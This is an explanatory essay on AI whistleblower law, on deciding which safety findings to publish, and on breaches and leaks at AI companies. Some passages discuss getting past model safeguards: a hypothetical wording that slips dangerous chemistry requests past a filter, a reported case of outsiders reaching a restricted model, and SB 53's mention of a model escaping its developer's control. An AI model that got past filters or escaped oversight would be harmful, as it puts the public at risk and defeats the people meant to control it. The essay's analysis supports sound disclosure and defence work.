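On 4 June 2024, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were little help because these laws focus on illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

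- Don't forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding equity.
- Give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
- Let staff discuss risks openly, as long as they protect trade secrets.
- Don't retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous process existed, staff should use it first. Until then, they wanted staff to remain free to raise their concerns publicly.

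Platformer found the accusations against OpenAI thin. Kokotajlo's only specific complaint to the New York Times was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. The signatories' confidentiality agreements may explain the lack of detail, but readers can't tell whether the signatories had nothing more serious to report or weren't allowed to report it.

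OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record. It had also created a hotline for anonymous concerns, which partly met the second request.

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI agreed that whistleblower protections have to exist, but thought the letter's fourth request was "obviously crazy". He argued that disclosing a frontier company's confidential information "can be outright dangerous", even with good motives, and that the letter would let safety staff do it whenever they judged it right. He also feared it would damage trust between safety staff and their colleagues. AI companies had let employees warn about AI in public as long as they didn't reveal confidential information. If safety staff might publish what they heard in a meeting, Achiam wrote, product teams would stop inviting them. He would have asked only for the freedom to discuss risks without using confidential material.

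Achiam's argument holds for some kinds of information, such as transcripts of tests for dangerous abilities, and an employee may misjudge which details matter. But it hardly applies to the fact that a company skipped a test. Achiam's narrower proposal would keep that fact secret too, because it is confidential.

His argument about trust depends more on the people involved. Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that colleagues had sought her views on launches even though she might delay them, because they trusted her to be reasonable. Mowshowitz agreed in his post that the fourth request went too far, though not as far as Achiam said. He distinguished firing people from suing them or taking their equity, and thought it reasonable to ask companies not to sue people for raising an alarm. This seems a sensible compromise, since a company can hardly keep sharing secrets with someone who has published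 them, but it doesn't need to ruin that person financially.

### Whom an employee may tell

No single US law protects all whistleblowers. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers only government employees, and private-sector workers rely on separate laws, each limited to particular kinds of wrongdoing. For people employed in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, state law matters most.

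California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe is a violation of law. They can tell a government agency, someone with authority over them, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, expands what they can report because it requires developers, among other things, to report serious incidents and follow their own published safety frameworks.

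SB 53 also protects some employees who report a danger even if nobody has broken a law. They can report it to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company, according to the text in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025). This protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal research group, says courts may have to decide who that includes.

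The danger must also be catastrophic, meaning that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Only certain incidents count:

- A model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- A model carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight.
- A model escapes the control of its developer or user.

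Under SB 53, a cyberattack that a person directs a model to carry out doesn't qualify, however large it is. New York's law covers significant danger to even one person. SB 53 also doesn't protect contractors or outside evaluators. An earlier version included contractors, but legislators removed them, according to an analysis by the California Assembly.

SB 53 requires large developers to provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates, and share reports and responses every quarter with officers and directors, except those accused in the report. An employee with a warning like Aschenbrenner's would now have a recognised route to the board, if the danger met SB 53's definition. LawAI warns that companies can probably work out who sent an anonymous report, and that SB 53 doesn't explicitly forbid them from trying.

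Even with these protections, an employee may struggle to show why they lost their job. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. SB 53 makes such disputes easier for the employees it covers. Once they show that their report probably contributed to the dismissal, the company has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, so the employee's own lawsuit is a bigger risk to a large company.

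**Trade-secret immunity.** The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets people, including contractors, reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. They can also include it in a court filing under seal. The immunity covers only liability under trade-secret law. It doesn't stop an employer from dismissing someone, and it doesn't address claims for breach of contract. It also doesn't cover a warning about a danger that is legal.

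**The European Union.** The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in many fields, including, since August 2026, breaches of the AI Act. It covers employees, contractors, former staff, and relatives who might face retaliation at work because of the report. People can report inside the company or go directly to a public authority. They can also go public if they have reported to an authority and it hasn't acted in time, normally within three months, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public. They aren't liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement if they reasonably believe the disclosure is necessary to reveal the breach.

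**The proposed federal law.** The U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law, or a failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths for a danger to qualify. It also covers security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI, which is close to the subject of Aschenbrenner's memo. An employee who won a case would get their job back, double their lost pay, and compensation that included legal costs. No contract could take these rights away.

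Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the bill in May 2025. PolicySoup's tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, lists it as still in committee. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. A House draft from the same month, U.S. Congress' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), also has a section on whistleblowers.

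The table compares the routes for someone who reasonably believes that their company has broken a law covering frontier AI.

| Recipient | US and California law now | EU law | Proposed federal act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager, or a colleague who can fix the problem | Protected | Protected | Protected |
| Board | Protected through the internal channel, and probably directly | Protected through the internal channel | Probably protected |
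| Regulator or attorney general | Protected | Protected | Protected |
| Member of Congress | Unclear | Doesn't apply | Protected |
| Own lawyer | Immunity under trade-secret law | Private advice, not a report | Not mentioned |
| Outside safety group | Not protected | Only under the conditions for going public | Not protected |
| Press | Not protected | Only under the conditions for going public | Not protected |

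Protecting people who raise concerns does less good if the official they warn can't act. LawAI notes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken a law, and that no federal authority has an established responsibility for catastrophic risks from AI. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), three other bills in Congress would create a regulator for frontier AI in the Commerce Department. None of them would override stronger state laws.

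### Telling a private safety group

Charlie Bullock, a senior policy director at LawAI, said he couldn't judge OpenAI's October 2026 dismissals without knowing what the three employees had shared and with whom. But he wrote that disclosure to an outside safety organisation is "not protected by any law that I'm aware of", and that it probably shouldn't be, Nolan reported.

Bullock's post didn't give his reasons, but there are good ones. Anyone can start a safety group, including a rival company or a foreign intelligence agency. A private group may also have no legal duty to protect what it learns. If the law protected disclosures to all these groups, a company would have little control over who received its secrets.

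A government official may not understand a technical warning that an outside evaluator might understand at once. Partly for this reason, the "Right to Warn" letter asked for access to an independent organisation with relevant expertise. A legislature could name organisations to receive such warnings and require them to keep secrets secure. Britain's official list of bodies to which workers can report wrongdoing already includes the NSPCC, a children's charity.

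Others want stronger protection in general. At the end of October, twenty House Democrats asked Sam Altman to protect whistleblowers at OpenAI, according to Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (2026). Koch argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) that the dismissals exposed the risks of self-policing.

### An engineer finds that a test was never run

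Suppose an engineer works in San Francisco for a large frontier developer. According to the company's published report on its newest model, staff tested whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, and it passed. She looks for the test records to reuse the code. There are none, and the scores in the report exactly match the previous model's.

She should first consider innocent explanations. A contractor may have run the test on other computers, or someone may have pasted in the wrong scores. She can ask the colleague responsible for the test where the records are. She should note the date, where she looked and what the colleague told her, and keep the note on the company's systems. If she copied the files to a personal account, the company would have a separate reason to dismiss her.

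If nobody can produce the records, she can tell her manager in writing. SB 53 forbids large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so an honest mistake might not be a violation. The law still protects her if she has reasonable cause to believe there was a violation, even if she turns out to be wrong. Once managers know the report is false, they will find it harder to claim good faith if they don't correct it. If the company promised this test in its safety framework, skipping it may itself be a violation.

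If her manager does nothing, she can send the board a report through the anonymous channel, and the directors should see it within about three months. That could be too slow if the model is already in use. She should assume the company can guess who sent the report, because she has been asking about the records. SB 53 guarantees access to the channel only for employees with responsibility for critical safety incidents, so she should check whether her company lets everyone use it.

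An employee with a safety concern can consult a lawyer at any stage, and should do so before telling anyone outside the company. This should be her own lawyer, because the company's lawyers represent the company. If she has to reveal a trade secret to explain the problem, federal law gives her immunity for what she tells her lawyer in confidence to report a suspected violation of the law.

California doesn't require her to try the internal routes before going to the attorney general. In her report, she can identify the model, quote the public claim about the test, explain why she thinks it is false, and say where the records should be. She doesn't need to include the test questions, transcripts of the model's answers, details of how the model works, or customers' data. Leaving these out also addresses most of Achiam's worry, and investigators can ask the company for them.

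Federal securities law may also protect her if her employer has sold shares to the public, as Anthropic did in November 2026, and repeated the false claim to investors. That protection would cover reports to her supervisor, a federal agency or a member of Congress. Without a securities violation, writing to a member of Congress is riskier, because SB 53 protects disclosures to a "federal authority" and LawAI doubts that this term includes members of Congress.

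If a company has authorised an employee to discuss its tests with an outside evaluator such as METR, she can answer the evaluator's questions within the limits of that permission. She should get the permission in writing, because she would be relying on the company's consent, not on whistleblower law. If she contacts an evaluator without permission, the company can probably dismiss her, even if what she says is true and reveals no technical details.

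The engineer also loses her legal protection in California if she goes to a journalist, and the company could sue her for breaking her confidentiality agreement. An engineer in the company's Paris office who found the same problem might be able to go public lawfully if the missing test breached the EU AI Act and the authorities had failed to act on an earlier report.

She would also have less protection if she were a contractor. Trade-secret law would still give her immunity for a confidential report to the attorney general, but SB 53 wouldn't stop the company from ending her contract in retaliation.

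## Deciding which safety findings to publish

A company that publishes a safety finding has to choose what to leave out, because some details may help people who want to misuse the model or companies that want to copy it. But if it publishes too little, other developers can't fix the same problem and nobody outside the company can check its claims.

### True information that can do harm

This problem is usually called an information hazard, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises from spreading true information, or from the chance that it will spread, when the information could cause harm or help someone cause it. The paper lists more than 30 types, and a few of them cover most decisions about AI safety findings.

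A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea whose specifics a capable reader can work out. An attention hazard can arise even when the information is already public, if somebody points out which part of it matters. Attackers have far more options than they can try, so anything that narrows the search helps them. Bostrom notes that the better defenders focus on their worst weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions are to an enemy.

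Other types depend on who gains or loses. An enemy hazard strengthens someone who wants to do harm. A competitiveness hazard strengthens a rival, who may mean no harm. An embarrassment hazard damages the reputation of the person or company the facts concern. A company could truthfully call a finding hazardous in any of these senses, but the public has little reason to want a finding kept secret only because it would embarrass someone.

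Bostrom thought that the best response to an information hazard is often to carry on as if it didn't exist, because the information does more good than harm. Trying to suppress information can also backfire. Peter Wright's *Spycatcher*, which Bostrom calls rather dull, became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

### How one finding helps several groups

| Finding | Defenders could | Attackers could | Rival developers could |
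|---|---|---|---|
| A model can help with a hard step in making a pathogen | Watch for orders of the materials that step needs | Learn which model to use and what to ask about | Test their own models for the same ability |
| A way of wording requests gets past a filter | Repair the filter | Use it the same day | Repair their own filters, and learn how this one works |
| A set of questions reveals dangerous knowledge | Run the test themselves | See what the testers don't check | Train on the questions, perhaps by accident, and distort their scores |
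| A method shows how a model stores what it knows | Look for signs of deception | Remove the refusals from a stolen model | Build a cheaper or more capable model |

For the first two findings, a company can often publish the conclusion and withhold the details. But even a short conclusion can create an attention hazard if it names the exact step where the model helped most.

Test questions lose their value once they leak into training data, so evaluators often publish their method, the scores and a few sample questions, and keep the rest private. Some publish everything with a marker that developers can use to filter the questions out of their training data, but this works only if developers use it.

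When test questions are private, outsiders can't check whether a question is ambiguous or its official answer is wrong. An evaluator who tests a model over the internet also sends every question to the company being tested, which could keep them. A private test therefore needs a supply of new questions. The evaluator can publish retired questions so that others can check past results.

Decisions about whether to publish are hardest for interpretability findings. Suppose researchers discover that a tenth of a model's network does nothing useful. Safety staff would then have less of the network to check for signs of deception, but a rival could remove the idle part of its own model to make the model cheaper to run. The researchers may not foresee the second use when they publish.

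The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, had this worry while working on the theory of safe AI. Its *2018 Update* (2018) explains the worry with two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic guarantees upper and lower limits for a calculation's result. It makes computing more reliable but no faster, so it is safe to publish. Probability theory doesn't enable a computer to recognise images by itself, but it was central to the invention of the neural networks that do. MIRI couldn't predict whether its own discoveries would be more like interval arithmetic or probability theory.

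### MIRI's private research

In 2018 MIRI made most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default". It would release a result only after an explicit decision, usually because it expected a particular benefit for safety. One reason for the policy was the risk of helping others build more powerful AI. Another was that researchers who expected to publish had been avoiding ideas that might turn out to be dangerous, and they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats. MIRI also believed that explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders would take a lot of time and wouldn't help them much.

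MIRI expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. Recruiting researchers, attracting donors and getting useful criticism from people elsewhere would all be harder. MIRI still thought the policy would speed up its research overall.

Two years later, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported that the main private project, begun in 2017, had "largely failed". Nate Soares, then the executive director, didn't know whether the staff had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was flawed. He didn't blame secrecy, and such an ambitious project might well have failed even if the research had been public.

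Secrecy made the failure less useful to everyone else. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* says that in some research areas, nobody really knows what MIRI tried or how it turned out. Publishing a failed approach could save another group from repeating it, and an outsider might notice a mistake the original team missed.

MIRI's secrecy also made it harder for outsiders to tell why it left other information unpublished. In a discussion of its 2025 fundraiser, one commenter assumed that MIRI withheld most of its work because of information hazards, and suggested that it could at least give the hours, cost and general type of its secret projects. A MIRI employee, giving a personal view, replied that MIRI published no complete list of its work and spending because it wanted the freedom to try unusual things without justifying each one, not because of information hazards.

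In 2023 MIRI turned mainly to policy and public communication. It now calls candour about its views on AI risk a good default, but that statement does not cover its technical results.

### Written rules at Conjecture and the frontier companies

Conjecture, an AI safety start-up, wrote its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) to avoid accidentally speeding up the development of artificial general intelligence. The policy classes each project as secret (shared with named people), private (shared with certain groups, such as another safety organisation) or public. Each secret or private project has a document that lists who knows about it and what they can tell others. Staff have to protect new ways to train networks faster. They also can't reveal that Conjecture is interested in a method someone else has published, because that would draw attention to it.

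These rules make it much easier to restrict a project than to make it public. Anyone can ask to start a project as secret, and the coordinator, Conjecture's chief executive Connor Leahy, has to justify refusing. Before a private project becomes public, every member has to agree, along with a strong majority of trusted outsiders. (Conjecture was still recruiting the outsiders when it released the policy.) One cautious member can therefore block publication, and this becomes more likely as a project grows. Staff are also meant to share secrets by talking rather than in writing, which reduces what a thief could steal but leaves safety reviewers with fewer records to check.

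The use of outside reviewers is worth copying, as is Conjecture's rule that risks to its own reputation don't count as hazards.

The frontier companies' clearest public rules cover only security flaws in software. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) applies to flaws the company finds in other organisations' products. Anthropic's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* commits the company to sending reports that a person has reviewed, at a pace the software's maintainers can handle. Neither policy covers what to publish about the dangers of the company's own models. What outside evaluators can publish about those dangers depends largely on individual contracts, such as the agreements that let METR tell readers about redactions.

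Anthropic is more cautious about flaws in its own systems. It supports researchers' right to publish their findings, but asks them not to reveal even that a flaw exists until it confirms in writing that they can. It also refers them to the general guidelines of HackerOne, which hosts Anthropic's terms. When Anthropic finds a flaw in someone else's software, it sets the timetable for disclosure itself.

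### Project Glasswing

In coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, gives them a fixed time to repair it, and then publishes the details. The delay protects users, and the deadline keeps the maker from ignoring the problem. Deadlines can also cause friction, as in 2015, when Google and Microsoft fell out after Google stuck to its 90-day limit and disclosed a flaw, according to Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens*.

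Anthropic's Project Glasswing has tested this system on a much larger scale. In April 2026 the company gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding software flaws, so that they could repair important software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by late May about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws, mostly in their own software. Anthropic was also scanning over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers. It published totals and a few examples but withheld details of unrepaired flaws.

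At first, Anthropic's partners had to keep what they found inside the programme. Quartz (2026) reported in May that Anthropic had begun to let them share findings and tools more widely, provided they followed responsible-disclosure standards. Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* lists security teams at other firms, government agencies, journalists and the public among those they can tell. Congressman Josh Gottheimer had written to Anthropic about the restrictions. An Anthropic spokeswoman said the partners themselves had originally asked for confidentiality. The change was probably good for security, because under the old terms a partner that discovered a common weakness couldn't warn others who had it too.

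People are now the bottleneck in this process. Anthropic (2026) gave these figures for open-source software on 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, including 3,225 without outside review | 5,087 |
| Repaired, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

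VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is much more critical. The security company counted only 217 findings marked as fixed out of nearly 38,000. In *Glasswing* (2026), Cornelißen compared this criticism with Anthropic's figures and judged it partly right and partly based on a misreading. Maintainers had never received most of the 38,000 findings, so they couldn't have fixed them. They had fixed about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic did report. Cornelißen adds that outsiders can't count the flaws that partners such as Microsoft find and quietly repair in their own products.

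VulnCheck also questions how 94% of the reviewed findings can be real when more than 1,600 findings were duplicates. Anthropic counts a duplicate as real if the flaw exists, even if someone had already reported it. The 94% figure therefore measures how often the model is right and overstates how useful its reports are.

By a rough calculation, this volume strains the deadlines. Anthropic reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects, or about 7.5 each, and said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to repair on average. A volunteer who repaired 7.5 such flaws one after another would need 15 weeks, which is longer than the 90 days Anthropic described in May. Under its current disclosure policy, Anthropic aims to publish details even sooner, after 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, or once a repair is available, unless there is a compelling security reason not to. Some maintainers have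 asked Anthropic to slow down. If it publishes on time, attackers may learn of unrepaired flaws, but if it waits, the deadline puts less pressure on makers who could have acted sooner.

In October Anthropic began offering free vulnerability scans to open-source projects that ask for them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) names the shortage of human reviewers as the service's main constraint. VulnCheck objects that the service leaves maintainers to check the results, and notes that curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. Because the service is opt-in, maintainers can at least decide how much of this work they can take on.

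Withholding details makes Anthropic's claims hard to check. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (June 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that the company "just says 'trust us'", which he called a big problem. Anthropic's partial answer was a public ledger of hashes, which are short codes that a computer calculates from documents. Changing one character of a document produces a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct a detailed report from its hash. Anthropic publishes the hash first and the details later, so anyone can confirm that it hasn't altered the report in between.

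This doesn't prove that a flaw is real or serious, and the commitment dates come from Anthropic's own records. The ledger also has to be current. According to *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), Anthropic launched it on 22 May and didn't update it for months. In June, VulnCheck found ten flaws that Anthropic still hadn't revealed after the 90-day deadline.

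Only part of this system works for dangerous findings about AI models. For example, nobody can repair every downloaded copy of an open-weight model. When a repair isn't possible, a company has to choose another time to reconsider keeping the finding secret.

### The case for openness, and hazards as an excuse

When a company publishes its methods, outsiders can repeat its tests and rivals can adopt the safeguards that work. Shared safeguards matter because a filter does very little to protect the public if attackers can get the help it blocks from another company's model. Regulators and customers can also compare the company's promises with its results.

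As with outside evaluations, a company may want secrecy to avoid embarrassment, and managers can call an unwelcome finding hazardous without technically lying. Bostrom warns that policies restricting information have often served special interests. He quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that many insiders' power comes mainly from their access to secrets, so they tend to see publication as dangerous.

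A company that says it is withholding something because it is too powerful can also be advertising its products. Schneier called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" and thought the press had repeated Anthropic's claims about Mythos uncritically. The danger may still be real, but the commercial benefit of claiming it is a good reason to let someone independent see the evidence.

Some privacy is still useful. Bostrom cites a study which found that publishing detailed transcripts of the US Federal Reserve's meetings seemed to discourage dissent and make the debates worse. A company can keep its internal safety discussions private for the same reason and still publish the test results.

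One way to tell whether a company is using sensitivity as an excuse to withhold a finding is to ask whether it would want the same finding kept secret if it concerned a rival's model. Another is to require a written reason that names who could cause harm, what they would learn and how they would use it; calling the finding sensitive wouldn't be enough. The company could also publish how many findings it withholds each year and the general reasons, without describing the findings themselves.

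### Working through one decision

Suppose testers at a large developer find a way to disguise dangerous chemistry requests. The disguise gets past the filter on the company's own model in 80 of 100 attempts, and it also works on two other companies' models and one open-weight model.

The testers first list who could use the finding. Even an attacker with no technical skill could use the exact wording immediately. The other developers need the wording to repair their filters. Regulators and customers mainly need to know that the filter failed, how often, and whether the repair works. Rivals would gain little commercially.

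Next, the company asks what an attacker could already find. It searches published papers and online forums. It also picks two capable employees who don't know the trick and gives them three days to get past the filter. Suppose the search turns up papers that describe the general idea, but nobody finds the wording that makes it work. The company would then add little risk by describing the general idea, but quite a lot by publishing the wording.

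This suggests releasing the finding in stages. On the first day, the company sends full details to the other affected developers, including whoever released the open-weight model. It repairs its own filter and has an outside evaluator repeat the test. After 30 days, it publishes the general method, the failure rates before and after the repair, and how long the weakness existed. It withholds the exact wording, because people may keep using the open-weight model for years. It also publishes a hash of the full report, so that it can't later change the report without detection.

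Before publication, the legal department asks to remove the filter's 80% failure rate from the report because it might help an attacker. A reviewer with no stake in the company's sales, such as an academic security specialist on a fixed fee, reads the full report and asks how an attacker would use the number now that the filter is repaired. Nobody can explain, so the number stays. If the company overruled the reviewer, it would have to say so in the published version.

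The company also sets a date, perhaps six months later, to review what it withheld. If the wording has appeared online by then, withholding it mostly keeps it from researchers. If the open-weight model is still popular and the wording still works on it, the company can withhold the wording for another six months, but someone has to write down a new reason. If no one does, the company publishes the full report.

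## Responding when information gets out

Sometimes information gets out before a company has decided whether to publish it. The company then has to find out what was exposed, stop more from getting out and warn the people at risk, usually before it knows exactly what happened.

### The record of known breaches

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, and no leading developer seems to have confirmed one since. RAND had counted one or two irreversible losses by 2024, but those were leaks rather than thefts.

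The closest case came in October 2026, when attackers broke into Fireworks AI, which runs and trains open models for other companies. According to *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), they reached "incomplete model weights" for a small number of customers. "Incomplete" could mean that training hadn't finished, in which case the model might still be usable, or that parts of the file were missing, in which case it probably wouldn't be.

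The lack of reported thefts is weak evidence that none have happened. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place. A state that stole a model would want to keep quiet, and the victim might too. An intruder with a valid password can look like an ordinary user. In October 2026, someone used a supplier's credentials to read driver's licence data that Uber had stored for that supplier, without setting off Uber's alerts.

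Suppose you think there is a 30% chance that at least one leading company has lost its weights. If such a theft had a 90% chance of becoming public, then hearing of none should lower your estimate to about 4%:

(0.3 × 0.1) ÷ (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7) ≈ 0.04

If a theft had a 20% chance of becoming public, your estimate that one had happened should fall only to about 26%. Nobody knows the real figure, but many of the breaches we know about came to light because a stranger found the files, a thief tried to sell them, or a company had to notify the people whose data it had lost. A spy who quietly copied a model might not be discovered in any of these ways.

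### Break-ins

ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* covers press reports that a hacker got into an internal OpenAI forum and stole product secrets. OpenAI hadn't confirmed the details at the time. It later said it had told its board, but the public didn't hear about the break-in until July 2024. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had fired in April 2024, argued that a state such as China could have got in just as easily. A forum is a good target for anyone seeking algorithmic insights, because staff explain their ideas there, often in a few sentences that are too short for a limit on outgoing data to stop.

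In May 2026 a group called TeamPCP stole 450 code repositories from the French developer Mistral AI, according to the OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an incident database. The repositories held source code and training data, and the group threatened to post them online if nobody bought them. Mistral confirmed a breach, linked it to a contaminated software development kit (a set of tools for programmers), and said its core systems and users' data were unaffected. Thieves who want a buyer have to advertise, so this kind of theft is much more likely than espionage to become public.

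### Configuration mistakes

Anthropic accidentally exposed internal information twice in one week in March 2026. The first exposure involved the system that stores material for its website. Every file in it was public unless somebody marked it private, and staff had forgotten to mark some. *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that anyone who knew how to query the system could retrieve nearly 3,000 unpublished files. They included a draft announcement of Mythos, a model Anthropic hadn't yet revealed, and plans for a private retreat for European chief executives.

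Nolan, a Fortune reporter, found the files herself, according to Quartz, and asked two security researchers to assess them. Anthropic closed access to the files after Fortune contacted it on 26 March and confirmed that it was testing a new model. It blamed human error and said the files contained no customer data and no details of its core infrastructure.

On 30 March Anthropic released a version of its programming tool, Claude Code, that included a source map. This type of file translates a program's compressed code back into readable form. InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026) reports that a security researcher, Chaofan Shou, noticed the file the next day and announced it on X. Anthropic promptly withdrew the package, but people had already copied the code more than 40,000 times, according to *Inside Claude Code*.

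The leak exposed about 500,000 lines of code for Claude Code's harness, the software that gives the model instructions for using other tools and sets some of its limits. It did not expose model weights or customer data. In *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*, Nolan (2026) says competitors could use the code to improve their own products. Roy Paz, a security researcher she consulted, thought it might also help skilled attackers look for ways around Anthropic's safeguards.

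Neither exposure involved an intruder, so Anthropic could end each one by changing a setting or withdrawing a file. Finding out who has copies is much harder, because downloading a public file doesn't trigger an alert. Nolan points out that AI coding tools can search a website for forgotten files automatically, so such mistakes are probably found sooner than they used to be.

### Failures at suppliers

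Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for customers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to Nolan's *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (2026). In March 2026 attackers got malicious code into LiteLLM, a free software library used with AI models, by corrupting other software it relied on. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), another AI-generated summary, says the attack exposed passwords and keys. Mercor was one of the victims, and TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026) traces its breach to a compromised LiteLLM update.

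Mercor confirmed the breach by 2 April. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). The breach may have revealed how these companies train their models, and it led to a class action on behalf of more than 40,000 people. An AI company could secure all its own software and still lose information through a supplier's supplier.

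The Mercor breach may also have helped outsiders use Mythos, which Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations. TechYes' *Anthropic claude mythos breach humiliation* cites a Bloomberg report that a group used information from the breach about Anthropic's other models to guess Mythos's online address. One member also had access through contract work evaluating Anthropic's models. Anthropic said it was investigating. If the report is right, the group got past the restriction without stealing the model. The stolen information would have looked fairly harmless on its own, and Anthropic could have made it useless by changing how it named its models' addresses.

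The Fireworks breach shows why it matters how soon a supplier warns its customers. Fireworks discovered on 6 October that someone was misusing its internal credentials. According to David's timeline, an intruder read Uber's data on 7 October, and Uber received a warning and cut the connection on 9 October. A warning on 6 October might have prevented the theft.

Fireworks first said it had no evidence that anyone had reached customers' models or datasets. A month later it reported that attackers had reached some of both. It also disclosed a second break-in, on 24 October, through a cloud provider that hosted its development machines. A person familiar with that breach told Bloomberg that it involved tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data (*Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks*, Claims Journal, 2026). Fireworks' first statement may have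 been accurate when it was written, but customers who took "no evidence" to mean that their data was safe would have lost a month in which they could have responded.

Fireworks contacted Notion, which makes software for organising documents, on 2 November. *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attackers had accessed AI chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of Notion customers' workspaces. Fireworks said it had no evidence that anyone had seen the prompts and answers passing through its service. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) explains that Notion had also used Fireworks to classify how customers used AI. The stolen transcripts may have come from that work, so both statements could be true.

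Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, suffered the most complicated attack. It had given Fireworks a key to stored records of coding sessions, mostly from 2025. An attacker got the key and copied the records, a few of which contained customers' passwords and keys that Cursor had failed to remove. According to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, the attacker used these to reach some of the company's internal tools and found old source code, customer support messages and more credentials there. On 29 October, the attacker used one of those credentials to plant a malicious copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace. It stayed there for about 11 hours and may have reached up to 5,000 users.

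David cautions that the public statements by Uber, Notion and Cursor don't establish that a single intrusion caused all three incidents.

### The steps of a response

A company should save its evidence first, because every later decision will depend on it. Many systems delete old logs automatically, and restarting a computer erases what was in its memory. Responders can copy the logs to a separate system that the intruder can't alter. They should also avoid discussing the response on the company's usual chat service until they know it is safe, because in a break-in like the one at OpenAI in 2023, the intruder might be reading the messages.

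Next, the company closes the route the information took. After a configuration mistake, this may take minutes. A break-in is harder to handle, because cutting off one stolen account alerts the intruder, who can switch to another that the company hasn't found. Watching for a few hours may reveal the other accounts, but this is too risky if the intruder can reach model weights. After a security failure at a supplier, the company can cancel the supplier's access keys before it knows exactly what happened. Cursor did this and also shut down more of its own services than the evidence required, restoring each one after a review. This interrupted some features for customers but left fewer services where the attacker could go unnoticed.

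Then the company replaces any credentials the intruder may have. Cursor replaced the exposed credentials first, starting with the most dangerous, and then every other credential in its internal systems. A company also has to search the stolen material for passwords, because the thief will do the same. As Cursor's case shows, old conversation records need this search as much as source code does.

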